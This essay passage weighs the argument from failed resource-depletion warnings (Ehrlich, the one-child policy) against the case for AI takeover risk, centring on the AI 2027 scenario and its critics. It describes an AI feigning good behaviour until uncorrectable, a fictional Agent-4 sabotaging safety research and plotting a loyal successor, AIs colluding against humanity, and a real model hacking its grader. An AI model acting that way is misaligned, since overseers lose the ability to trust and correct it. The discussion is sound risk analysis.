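The resource forecasts are linked more directly to policy in China, through *The Limits to Growth*. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, in *Just One Child* (2008), traces the one-child policy to a group led by Song Jian, who designed missile guidance systems. Weapons scientists had kept their computers and their access to leaders under Mao Zedong, while most Chinese social scientists had lost their jobs and data. At a 1978 congress on control theory in Helsinki, Song learned of European work that applied the Club of Rome's approach to population. He brought the methods back to China, but not the criticisms they had drawn since 1972.

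Control theory deals with steering a system towards a target, as when an engineer adjusts a missile's fins to correct its course. In Song's model, the number of children per woman took the place of the fins, and the target was the population a century later. If women have three children each, about half of them girls, and nearly all the girls survive, each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the one before, and after three generations there are about 2.7 times as many births. If women have one child each, each generation is less than half the size of the last, and births fall to about a tenth of their original number after three generations.

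Song's group projected that China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080 at three children per woman, and fewer than 400 million at one. They put the ideal population at about 650 to 700 million and calculated that only a rapid move to one child would bring the country close to that within a century. Other Chinese researchers had proposed letting couples have two children, several years apart. Greenhalgh argues that this proposal lost because Song's curves looked like exact science, although his estimate of the ideal population rested on guesses about future food, water and income. His model also assumed that families would reliably follow instructions. Many instead hid births, and many aborted girls in order to have a son.

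In September 1980 China's Communist Party published an open letter urging couples to have only one child. Enforcement varied by place and period, and peaked in 1983, when doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions. The government ended the policy only at the start of 2016.

Other scholars doubt that Song mattered so much. Senior leaders were already calling for one child per couple in 1979, before his projections reached them, because they wanted income per person to rise quickly. These scholars think the leaders used Song's figures to justify a decision they had largely made. Greenhalgh's account is stronger at explaining why the rule became so strict and so nearly universal when gentler plans were available. The idea of limiting births plainly didn't come from Europe, and Greenhalgh's account doesn't require that it did. China had campaigned forcefully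 for later marriage and fewer children since the early 1970s, and births per woman had fallen from nearly six in 1970 to fewer than three in 1979.

That earlier fall also undermines the main defence of the policy. Chinese officials have said it prevented 400 million births, but this figure includes the effect of the 1970s campaign and assumes births would not have declined much further without compulsion. Births declined in Thailand and South Korea without a one-child rule.

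### The verdicts on Ehrlich

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and his obituaries revived the argument over his predictions. The *New York Times* called them "premature", and Fumento objected that the word implies he was wrong only about timing. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, wrote that people had both honoured and harshly criticised him for his warnings. In This Is My Earth's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich and His Ecological Legacy*, a friend praised his curiosity and his refusal to stay silent about environmental destruction.

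Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, wrote that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, but also helped make contraception and abortion more widely available. The link to China is the weakest of these claims, since Greenhalgh's evidence points to the Club of Rome and not to *The Population Bomb*. A Breakthrough Institute essay, *The Cruelty Is the Point*, also criticises Ehrlich but presents him as one of a long line of environmental pessimists, which fits the history of both countries better than treating him as the source.

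Dorling also criticises a formula that Ehrlich published with John Holdren in 1971, which says that environmental impact is population times affluence times technology, or

I = P × A × T

Affluence here means consumption per person, so A is total consumption C divided by P. Dorling substitutes C/P for A, cancels P, and concludes that impact equals C × T and doesn't depend on population. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because total consumption itself depends on how many people are consuming. If population doubles and each person consumes as much as before, C doubles too. The formula's main weakness as a guide to the future is that its three terms can change together. If a larger population invents cleaner methods, as Julian Simon would have expected, T falls while P and A rise.

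On 18 November 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a tribute that called Ehrlich a "visionary". Demsas replied in *The Argument* on 3 December. She complained that the tribute gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph, put the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks, and did not mention his support for forced sterilisation. She compared Ehrlich with Stephen Hawking, whom the journal had also honoured and whose 1971 prediction about merging black holes physicists confirmed in 2025. Her complaint is fair, because the famine forecasts made Ehrlich famous and could be checked as readily as Hawking's prediction.

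Ehrlich conceded little. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) maintained that the basic message of *The Population Bomb* had become even more important over the forty years since it appeared. According to Dorling, Paul Ehrlich never expressed regret about the policies his work had encouraged. Some readers did regret believing him. Econlib's *A Sad Sad Ehrlich Story* quotes a letter to the *Wall Street Journal* from Kenneth Emde of Minnesota, who read the book as a student, took it to heart, and now has no grandchildren.

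## The argument from failed warnings to AI risk

Critics of AI safety often bring up Paul Ehrlich because they think people who expect AI to kill or subjugate humanity are repeating his mistake. But people worried about AI are not predicting a resource shortage, so their argument has to be explained first.

### The case for AI takeover risk

AI takeover risk is the risk that AI systems more capable than people pursue aims of their own and permanently remove human control. AI is improving fast and may soon do most intellectual work better than people can, including AI research, so each generation of systems could speed up work on the next. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks right instead of programming its aims directly, so they can't be sure which aims it has learned. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, computers and influence, and with no one able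 to switch the system off. Even without any hostility to people, a capable system could therefore have a reason to behave well for as long as they can correct it, and to stop once they can't. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an article in New Scientist, draws an analogy with humans, who outcompeted other species for resources and drove many of them extinct. AI could likewise deprive people of what they need to survive, or displace them economically and politically.

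Many AI researchers think this could happen. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 of them, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two individual estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on giving AI the aims its developers intend at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI disaster in the next year alone at perhaps 20%, but he includes disasters that wouldn't kill everyone, such as a major war that AI sets off.

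### Who compares AI with depletion

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) makes the comparison most bluntly. It opens with a quote from Ehrlich, "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", which a reader might attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. Yudkowsky had just written in *Time* that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". According to the essay, both men are fatalists, people can "innovate out of resource scarcity", and Yudkowsky will prove just as wrong as Ehrlich.

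The essay's charge of fatalism is hard to reconcile with its complaint that Yudkowsky wants governments to track sales of AI chips and bomb rogue data centres, since someone who thought nothing could be done would not propose these measures. The essay is better when it discusses AI directly. Yudkowsky compares fighting a superhuman AI to playing chess against a computer, and the essay replies that chess, unlike the real world, is a bounded game that a machine can play against itself millions of times. That is a reason for doubt whether or not Ehrlich's predictions failed. The essay also doubted that anyone was close to building such a system, which was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now.

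In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis calls AI "the latest in a series of panics". His list of catastrophes that never occurred includes the population bomb, peak oil, the energy crisis and the zombie apocalypse. But nobody seriously forecast zombies, and the energy crises of 1973 and 1979 did occur. Lewis also includes a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, because Covid-19 killed 7 million, but that figure counts only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was much closer to the truth than most on the list.

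Lewis makes an exception for nuclear war, which he considers the only technological threat to human existence that was ever real. He bases this on specific facts about the weapons, which included thousands of warheads on missiles that could reach their targets in under 40 minutes. Warnings should be judged on such specifics, including warnings about AI.

In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) compares methods as well as tone. He argues that Ehrlich made rough calculations about exponential growth, World3 backed them with charts and simulations, and AI forecasters now do the same for machine intelligence. He thinks computers lend all these forecasts an "illusory objectivity". He is partly right. One of his targets is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, in which AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. So much detail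 can make a story seem more probable than it is. But Recht says much the same about climate simulations, and the climate has warmed, so a resemblance to World3 doesn't distinguish false warnings from true ones.

Recht's final argument further weakens the comparison. He calls the AI scenarios "design documents, not forecasts" because they describe machines that companies openly want to build and have enormous sums to spend on. No mining company was trying to exhaust the world's copper. If Recht is right, forecasts of AI's abilities are more likely to come true than forecasts of depletion were, but his argument doesn't settle whether people would lose control of AI.

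Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts AI at the end of a series that includes the bomber, nuclear war, *The Population Bomb*, *The Limits to Growth* and global warming. The political scientist John Mueller gives a similar series in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), but includes no depletion warnings. The failed warnings he lists are forecasts of world war, followed by alarm about Japan, China and terrorism.

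Several of these critics worry about the harm false alarms can do. Pessimists Archive warns that a pause in AI research would delay new drugs and lead to deaths, and cites the forced sterilisations in India and the one-child policy in China. Lewis expects needless rules to stifle economies. These are good reasons to examine a warning carefully before acting on it, but they are not evidence that it is false.

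### Pinker and Alexander

In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker listed AI among supposed doomsdays, after overpopulation and resource shortages. He credited technology and markets with repeatedly proving forecasts of depletion wrong. He compared AI with the Y2K bug, the two-digit date problem that caused little trouble in 2000, but his reasons had nothing to do with depletion.

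One reason Pinker gave was that people confuse intelligence with dominance. The two go together in humans, but a designed intelligence need not want to rule. He also found the usual stories of AI disaster incoherent, because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge untested, and an AI that can rewire brains but misunderstands its instructions.

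The first of these is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence brings a lust for power. It is a weaker answer to the takeover argument, in which a system seeks power only as a means to some other aim. The second answers stories about misunderstood instructions, but a system could understand exactly what people want and still have learned to pursue something else.

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considered such debates a spectator sport, but he stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander (2026) answered Pinker's arguments one by one on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

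Pinker first objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answered that he needs to claim only that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point they will surpass people. He accepted that progress must eventually level off, but saw no reason why it should do so just short of human ability.

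Alexander added that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In 2022 he and Pinker argued about models that could not add one trophy to two. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Here Alexander also argues from failed predictions, in this case Pinker's. His argument is better than the one from Ehrlich because it concerns one person's repeated forecasts about the same technology. But it supports only the claim that AI will become more capable than people. It does not show that such a system would try to take control, nor does it refute Pinker's point about experiments, since even a very intelligent system might have to wait for results.

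Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, noting that Alexander had put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker distrusts such numbers, and in the earlier essay he called them a readout of someone's subjective confidence, since no one can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes. Robbins's satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), quotes a shorter version, "moods with decimal points". Pinker is right about where the numbers come from, but an estimate of 1% or 0.01% is just as subjective, so his objection is no reason to prefer a low number to a high one.

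### Counting the failures

The simplest argument from history is that earlier warnings of catastrophe failed, so the warning about AI will fail too. In a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called this the coffeepocalypse argument, after a social media thread about people who once feared coffee. He compared it to reasoning that because someone was wrong to think halibut aren't fish, AI must also be a fish.

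His serious objection is that the lists of failures are selective. People worried too little about tobacco and about lead in petrol, both of which did great harm. Anyone who dismisses a new warning because old ones failed needs to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has. He also questions how the examples were chosen. Suppose there are a hundred ways to compare the Russian and Ukrainian armies, and someone who hopes to show that Russia will win reports that it has good tanks. The listener learns only that Russia is ahead in at least one of the hundred. A comparison chosen at random would be slightly more informative.

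A list of failed warnings doesn't show how often warnings fail. If history contains 500 warnings, a critic can list 20 that failed whether the failure rate is 95% or 10%. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that people also count successful warnings, such as the one about the ozone layer, as failures.

Alexander admits that his own side also argues from past mistaken predictions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard discovered how to produce one. The example shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but few people doubted that.

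Even a complete list of warnings would be hard to score, because people disagree about which ones came true. Between the world wars, the British politician Stanley Baldwin and many others warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Mueller and Palladium treat this as a failed prophecy, while Alexander puts the Second World War among the prophecies of mass death that came true. Palladium estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, so the terrible war Baldwin predicted did come, but European civilisation survived it. Baldwin gave his warning in 1932, which counts against a friend's view, reported by another reader, that no one predicts such events far enough ahead to count.

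Suppose that someone nevertheless compiled a fair list of 20 comparable warnings and found that all 20 had failed. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next one comes true. If s of n past warnings came true, and every possible success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With s = 0 and n = 20, the rule gives 1/22, or about 4.5%. With 100 failures out of 100, it still gives about 1%. So a perfect record of failure would be a reason to lower a high estimate of AI risk, but it would not make the risk negligible. The rule also treats every warning as equally well argued.

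Extinction warnings pose a further problem because nobody could look back on one that came true. Suppose 1,000 worlds each receive five such warnings. If each warning has a 10% chance of coming true, about 590 worlds survive all five. If the chance is 1%, about 951 survive. In both cases, historians in every surviving world will find that all five warnings were false.

One can reply that survival is still some evidence of low risk, since more worlds survive when the risk is low. In this example, survival modestly favours the lower figure, by 951 to 590, or about 1.6 to 1. Frequent extinction risks should also leave survivors with a history of near misses. None of this excuses the depletion forecasters, because the famines and oil shortages they expected would have left billions of people alive to observe them.

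Mueller complains that a forecast of a 10% risk can never be wrong. If humanity is still here in ten years, he writes, the alarmists can say they were "90 percent right". He has a point, since someone who put the risk at 10% and someone who put it at 0.1% would both have expected to survive. Pessimists Archive similarly asks how long the world must go on before Yudkowsky admits his error. But some AI forecasters also make claims that people can check sooner. Wennerberg reports that in November 2026 the AI Futures Project predicted that an AI able to match the staff of an AI company would arrive in 2027. If 2028 begins without one, the group will have been wrong about the first step of its argument. The AI's arrival would still leave the later steps, about aims and control, unsettled.

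The best defence of the simple argument came from another of Alexander's readers, who suggested that most people really follow a different rule, that threats usually come to nothing if the people spreading them stand to gain. The rule is sensible when applied to salesmen. On AI, Alexander replied in his 2026 essay that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the heads of those companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. The survey supports the first claim. But academics may also benefit if their field seems important, so the survey reduces the suspicion of self-interest without removing it.

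### The argument from adaptation

Palladium concedes that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate apart from the general pattern. A stronger argument from history does this. It asks why the depletion warnings failed and whether the AI warnings have the same flaw. It has three premises:

1. Depletion warnings failed because they left out adaptation.
2. Warnings of AI takeover leave it out too.
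3. Adaptation would work as well against AI as it did against scarcity.

The critics provide the parts of this argument, but none sets it out in full. Pinker (2019) comes close to stating the first premise in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*. He criticises the writer Eric Zencey, who thought an apocalypse was approaching, for "finite-resource, static-technology thinking" that ignores human innovation. Pessimists Archive moves straight from innovation in farming to confidence about AI, which makes sense only if something like the other two premises is true. Mueller agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, which is a version of the third premise.

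The first premise is largely true for food, metals and fuels, but it should say that forecasters underestimated adaptation, not that they forgot it. Jevons, the World3 team, and Campbell and Laherrère all considered substitutes or better technology. The second premise should therefore be that AI warnings leave out adaptation or badly underestimate it, since a forecaster who mentions adaptation could still underestimate it.

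The second premise depends on what the arguments for AI risk contain. The third depends on whether people would get a clear signal and enough time to act on it, as copper users did and Newfoundland's cod fishermen did not.

An invented example shows how much turns on these two premises. Suppose someone puts the risk of AI takeover at 20%, but would lower this to 1% if the AI case were like the depletion case in both respects. If s is the chance that it is, the estimate should be

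s × 1% + (1 − s) × 20%

An even chance gives 0.5% + 10% = 10.5%.

| Chance that the cases are alike | Estimate of the risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 10.5% |
| 75% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 1% |

To get below 2%, this person would have to be about 95% sure that the cases are alike. That much confidence is hard to reach because both premises have to be true. Someone who is 70% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, is 49% sure of both and ends up at 10.7%.

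The 1% and 20% figures are both arbitrary. If a likeness to the failed warnings lowered the estimated risk from AI only to 5%, a 50% chance of that likeness would give an overall estimate of 12.5%. Someone whose 20% estimate already makes a realistic allowance for adaptation has no reason to lower it on these grounds, because the second premise is false for that estimate.

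## Whether AI risk arguments leave out adaptation

The second premise is that people who warn of AI takeover leave out adaptation or badly underestimate it. The philosopher Stefan Schubert called this kind of mistake sleepwalk bias. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016), he argued that forecasters too often assume people will sleepwalk into a disaster, although people who see one coming usually work hard to prevent it. His examples include Marx's forecast of revolution, predicted resource shortages and the Y2K bug.

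Schubert suggested two causes. First, extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Second, forecasters drift between predicting what will happen and warning what will happen if no one acts. They have a reason to do this, because a conditional warning sounds mild when everyone knows that someone will act, and a flat prediction of disaster is more likely to change what people do.

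But people do sometimes sleepwalk, and Schubert listed five conditions that make it more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- People can't easily observe it or tell whether it will happen. Schubert's examples were the 2008 financial crisis and "possibly AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.
- People can see it, but they care more about immediate concerns.
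- The people who would have to act are in conflict, or each hopes that others will bear the cost.
- The problem is technically harder than it seemed.

The northern cod met at least three of these conditions: scientists overestimated the stock, ministers feared for jobs, and before 1977 any country's trawlers could take the fish. Copper met almost none. Schubert thought forecasters pay too little attention to such differences. He considered the bias a reason to worry somewhat less about threats to humanity's survival, but not to work less on them, because an optimistic forecast can defeat itself too. His examples are not a fair sample, so they can't show how common the bias is. It is more useful to check whether a particular forecast explains why people would react too late.

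### Human responses in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a good text to check because its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, they say they hope the events they depict will not happen, and deny mixing prediction with recommendation. They therefore can't answer the charge of sleepwalk bias by saying they only meant to warn.

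In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. The figure reaches 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September, when a year's progress takes about a week. Training rewards results that look good, and OpenBrain can check honesty only in narrow areas. Its September model, Agent-4, ends up wanting to succeed at its tasks and gain influence, and treats the company's rules as an annoying constraint. It secretly does poor work on the safety research that might expose it, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

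People in the scenario respond many times before the story divides into two endings:

| Date | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Development continues |
| July 2027 | Outside evaluators find that a new model could help amateurs make biological weapons | OpenBrain releases it, relying on its safeguards against misuse |
| July 2027 | Rival companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain | The president supports OpenBrain |
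| August 2027 | Officials plan emergency shutdowns and discuss an arms control treaty | They prefer to extend the lead over China |
| September 2027 | Safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work | The evidence is circumstantial |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower goes to the press, Congress issues subpoenas, and officials join a committee overseeing OpenBrain | The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 |

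In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. China then offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the president refuses. The next model, Agent-5, wins officials' trust with good advice and ordinary lobbying. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal at humanity's expense, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down and makes its AI's reasoning readable, and people stay in control.

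So *AI 2027* does include adaptation. World3 had no price signal, whereas this scenario has several kinds of warning, and many people act on them. They fail because the evidence is ambiguous, China is two months behind, the technical problem is hard, and time is very short. These reasons match Schubert's conditions. The safety researchers discover the sabotage in September, and the scenario describes December as probably the last month in which people could have kept control. At a year's progress per week, those three months contain more than a decade of research.

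AI 2027 says that AI progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in its story. If everything happened five times slower, the three months would become fifteen, which would give Congress and diplomats a realistic chance to act, but if everything happened five times faster, they would have less than three weeks. Two committee members could also have reversed the vote. People nearly react in time in the race ending, so it is weak evidence that they would fail.

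In the race ending of AI 2027, people use the argument from failed warnings to dismiss concerns about Agent-5. They remember earlier alarms about AI-made weapons, disinformation and stock market crashes that came to nothing, and by 2028 safety advocates are the butt of jokes. This is plausible, but it makes the race ending hard to test while it is under way, because a year of good behaviour would look the same whether the AI was safe or waiting to take over.

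### Buterin's objection

*AI 2027* describes politics in much more detail than defence. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, mainly objected that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it was. Yet the scenario's own infographic shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters and sensors in people's buildings. He left aside whether AI would advance as fast as the scenario predicts and whether it would be dangerous by default.

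He applied this to each of the AI's main weapons. For disease, he estimated that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission fourfold, instant detection and quarantine threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where no one is immune, so the reduction would bring this down to one at most, and outbreaks could not grow. The multiplication assumes that nearly everyone has all three protections and that their effects don't overlap, which would be hard to achieve by 2030. But a partial defence could be enough for Buterin's argument, because an AI that already held a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

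Buterin expected defenders to eventually win against hackers, because a developer with an excellent bug-finding AI can fix flaws before releasing the software. To counter persuasion by AI, he proposed that people use their own loyal AI systems to check what other systems tell them. Politicians, civil servants and programmers would need these most.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered point by point. He mainly replied that no one in the race ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain's and China's AIs develop nearly all the new medicines and machines, so they can neglect whatever would obstruct a takeover. He added that a loyal AI six months behind would probably lose to them.

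The researcher Tom Davidson objected in the same discussion that building factories and weapons takes years, so a six-month lag need not be fatal. He also suggested a way to catch an AI that neglects defence. The company's staff could ask human experts for their 50 best ideas and compare them with the AI's list. If the AI had left out a good idea, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo thought the staff would disagree about what a missing idea meant. He compared them to the public today, which does not want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power but can't agree on which of OpenAI's omissions are sinister.

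Kokotajlo conceded some of Buterin's points. He said real events would probably be messier than the scenario, more like a war than a single strike, and that slower progress would leave more room for defence. He agreed that building one dominant AI and hoping it is safe should not be the only plan.

Buterin was right that the scenario includes little about defence. But defence barely improves in the scenario because all the AIs capable of building it are working against people. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone would have a trustworthy AI close to the frontier. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more general doubt. He asked why, if defence keeps pace with attack, no one had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before those delusions appeared. This is only one example, but it illustrates that people may not build a defence in time even when they are able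 to.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adaptation to work for a different reason. They think AI will spread slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and describes preparations for catastrophic risk as unfinished but "on track".

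The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, quotes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The pair had reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or setting insurance prices. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because complex models are hard to test for safety. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to learn safely on real roads, whereas the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours. Although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

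The AI Futures Project answered that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cited surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures show that people will adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, but not that they will hand over control. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan, for example, still chooses the treatment.

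Some of the dispute is about speed. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being useful in most jobs to being used in most jobs. He guesses AI will take ten years, perhaps less because AI can help companies install it. Ten years is faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but still leaves time for a good deal of adaptation.

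The more important disagreement is about where the danger arises. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI causes harm mainly when people deploy it, so they think their argument holds even if research speeds up without limit. In *AI 2027*, the decisive events happen inside one company, which never releases Agent-4. The takeover requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly, so slow adoption by hospitals and insurers wouldn't prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap in a reply to a scenario about an arms race.

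Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the AI Futures Project about AI's abilities. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting world events, or than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. The disagreement matters less for *AI 2027* than it seems, because the project says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical lobbyist.

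Another factual question is whether people can control an AI more capable than they are by auditing and monitoring it. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can. They also think society should add defences wherever attacks occur, such as email filters and browser warnings against phishing, an approach they call resilience. The AI Futures Project values monitoring as a way to gain time, but compares relying on it against a superhuman AI to relying on ordinary web security against a foreign intelligence service.

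Narayanan and Kapoor classify takeover as a "speculative" risk because no one yet knows whether its probability is greater than zero. The AI Futures Project compares this attitude to that of people in early March 2020 who trusted history and doubted that Covid-19 would become a disaster, while others extended its growth curve and were right. The pandemic shows that simple extrapolation sometimes works, but it is as selective an example as Ehrlich's famine predictions.

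### Revised forecasts

Both groups have since revised what they wrote. In July 2025 *AI 2027* moved its median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers to a year and a half later. In November it added that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI, and that its median estimates had been somewhat later. Kokotajlo wished he had taken a colleague's advice to call it *AI 2028*. But the November 2026 forecast that Wennerberg reported again puts a similar milestone in 2027.

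In 2026 Kokotajlo's team followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends but does not predict. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI progress, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety work. The scenario shows that the team thinks adaptation could succeed if governments gave themselves more time.

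Narayanan and Kapoor never gave dates precise enough to revise, and the AI Futures Project complained that it could not get them to commit to a timeline. They have clarified their position, though, explaining in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" was not meant to make adapting to AI sound trivial. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, says policymakers must invest heavily in resilience or be forced into harsher and less effective measures, such as trying to stop AI from spreading, so their optimism depends on what governments do.

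The second premise is false of *AI 2027* if it means that the warnings ignore adaptation. *AI 2027* could still underestimate adaptation, and it would if AI research accelerates much less than it forecasts, or if someone builds a trustworthy AI soon enough to help with defence.

### Responses by late 2026

By late 2026 companies and governments were already responding to AI risk, in some ways much as *AI 2027* had imagined. For example, developers monitor their models' reasoning. *AI 2027* cites a case in which OpenAI's researchers caught a model cheating the system that graded its work during training, partly because the model had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. The scenario predicts that this kind of check will stop working once AI systems reason in a form people can't read, which happens in March 2027 in the story. It adds that if AI still reasons in mostly honest English when it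 takes over AI research, bad aims will be much easier to notice and the outlook will be better.

Companies also respond after something has gone wrong. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an update that the AI Futures Project describes as untested. Its developer, xAI, briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. Fixing a problem afterward may be enough for offensive posts, but it would come too late for an AI takeover. The AI Futures Project also estimated that in 2025 all companies together employed only about 125 researchers on aligning advanced AI with human aims, while Microsoft alone had more than 400 people working on bias, privacy and fairness. The figure of 125 is rough because it rests on a 2022 projection.

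In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release. But testing before release comes late if the danger arises while a company is using a model internally, as it does in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, a company called OpenBrain has promised Britain's safety institute similar access, but it applies the promise only to public releases, so the institute never learns about the newer models.

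Legislation has come more slowly. An ambitious California safety bill failed in 2024, and in mid-2025 the AI Futures Project reported that no bill on catastrophic misalignment had become law. That September, California adopted a milder bill that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 through an amendment in force since July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and medical devices, so the delay is weak evidence about takeover risk. The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images, a harm that voters can easily see.

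Some company leaders have publicly supported slowing down, but Schubert's fourth condition still applies: a company that slows alone falls behind its competitors, and agreeing to slow together may be illegal.

All these responses have dealt with AI less capable than Agent-4, so they are weak evidence of how people would cope with a system like it. AI's limited ability has also protected people, but that isn't adaptation, and the protection weakens as models improve. *AI 2027* cites an estimate by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, that the length of the coding tasks AI could handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. In a year, tasks become about three times as long at the first rate and eight times as long at the second. Buterin wrote that if the slower trend continued, AI could work alone for the equivalent of a whole human career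 by the mid-2030s. Even the slower trend would leave people less than ten years to improve their safeguards.

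## Whether adaptation would work against AI as it did against scarcity

The third premise of the argument from failed warnings is that adaptation would work as well against AI as it did against scarcity. Copper users adapted because they had warning from rising prices, years to respond, and chances to correct their mistakes, and because the ore could not counter what they did. They also kept inventing. Some of these conditions apply to AI more than others.

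| | Metals and fuels | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Higher prices | Accidents, lawsuits and lost customers |
| Time to respond | Years or decades | Disputed |
| Opposition | None from the ore | Possibly from the AI itself |
| Reversibility | Most shortages end | Most accidents can be put right, but a takeover could not |
| Ingenuity | Relieves the shortage | Improves both AI and the safeguards |

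### Whether accidents work like a rising price

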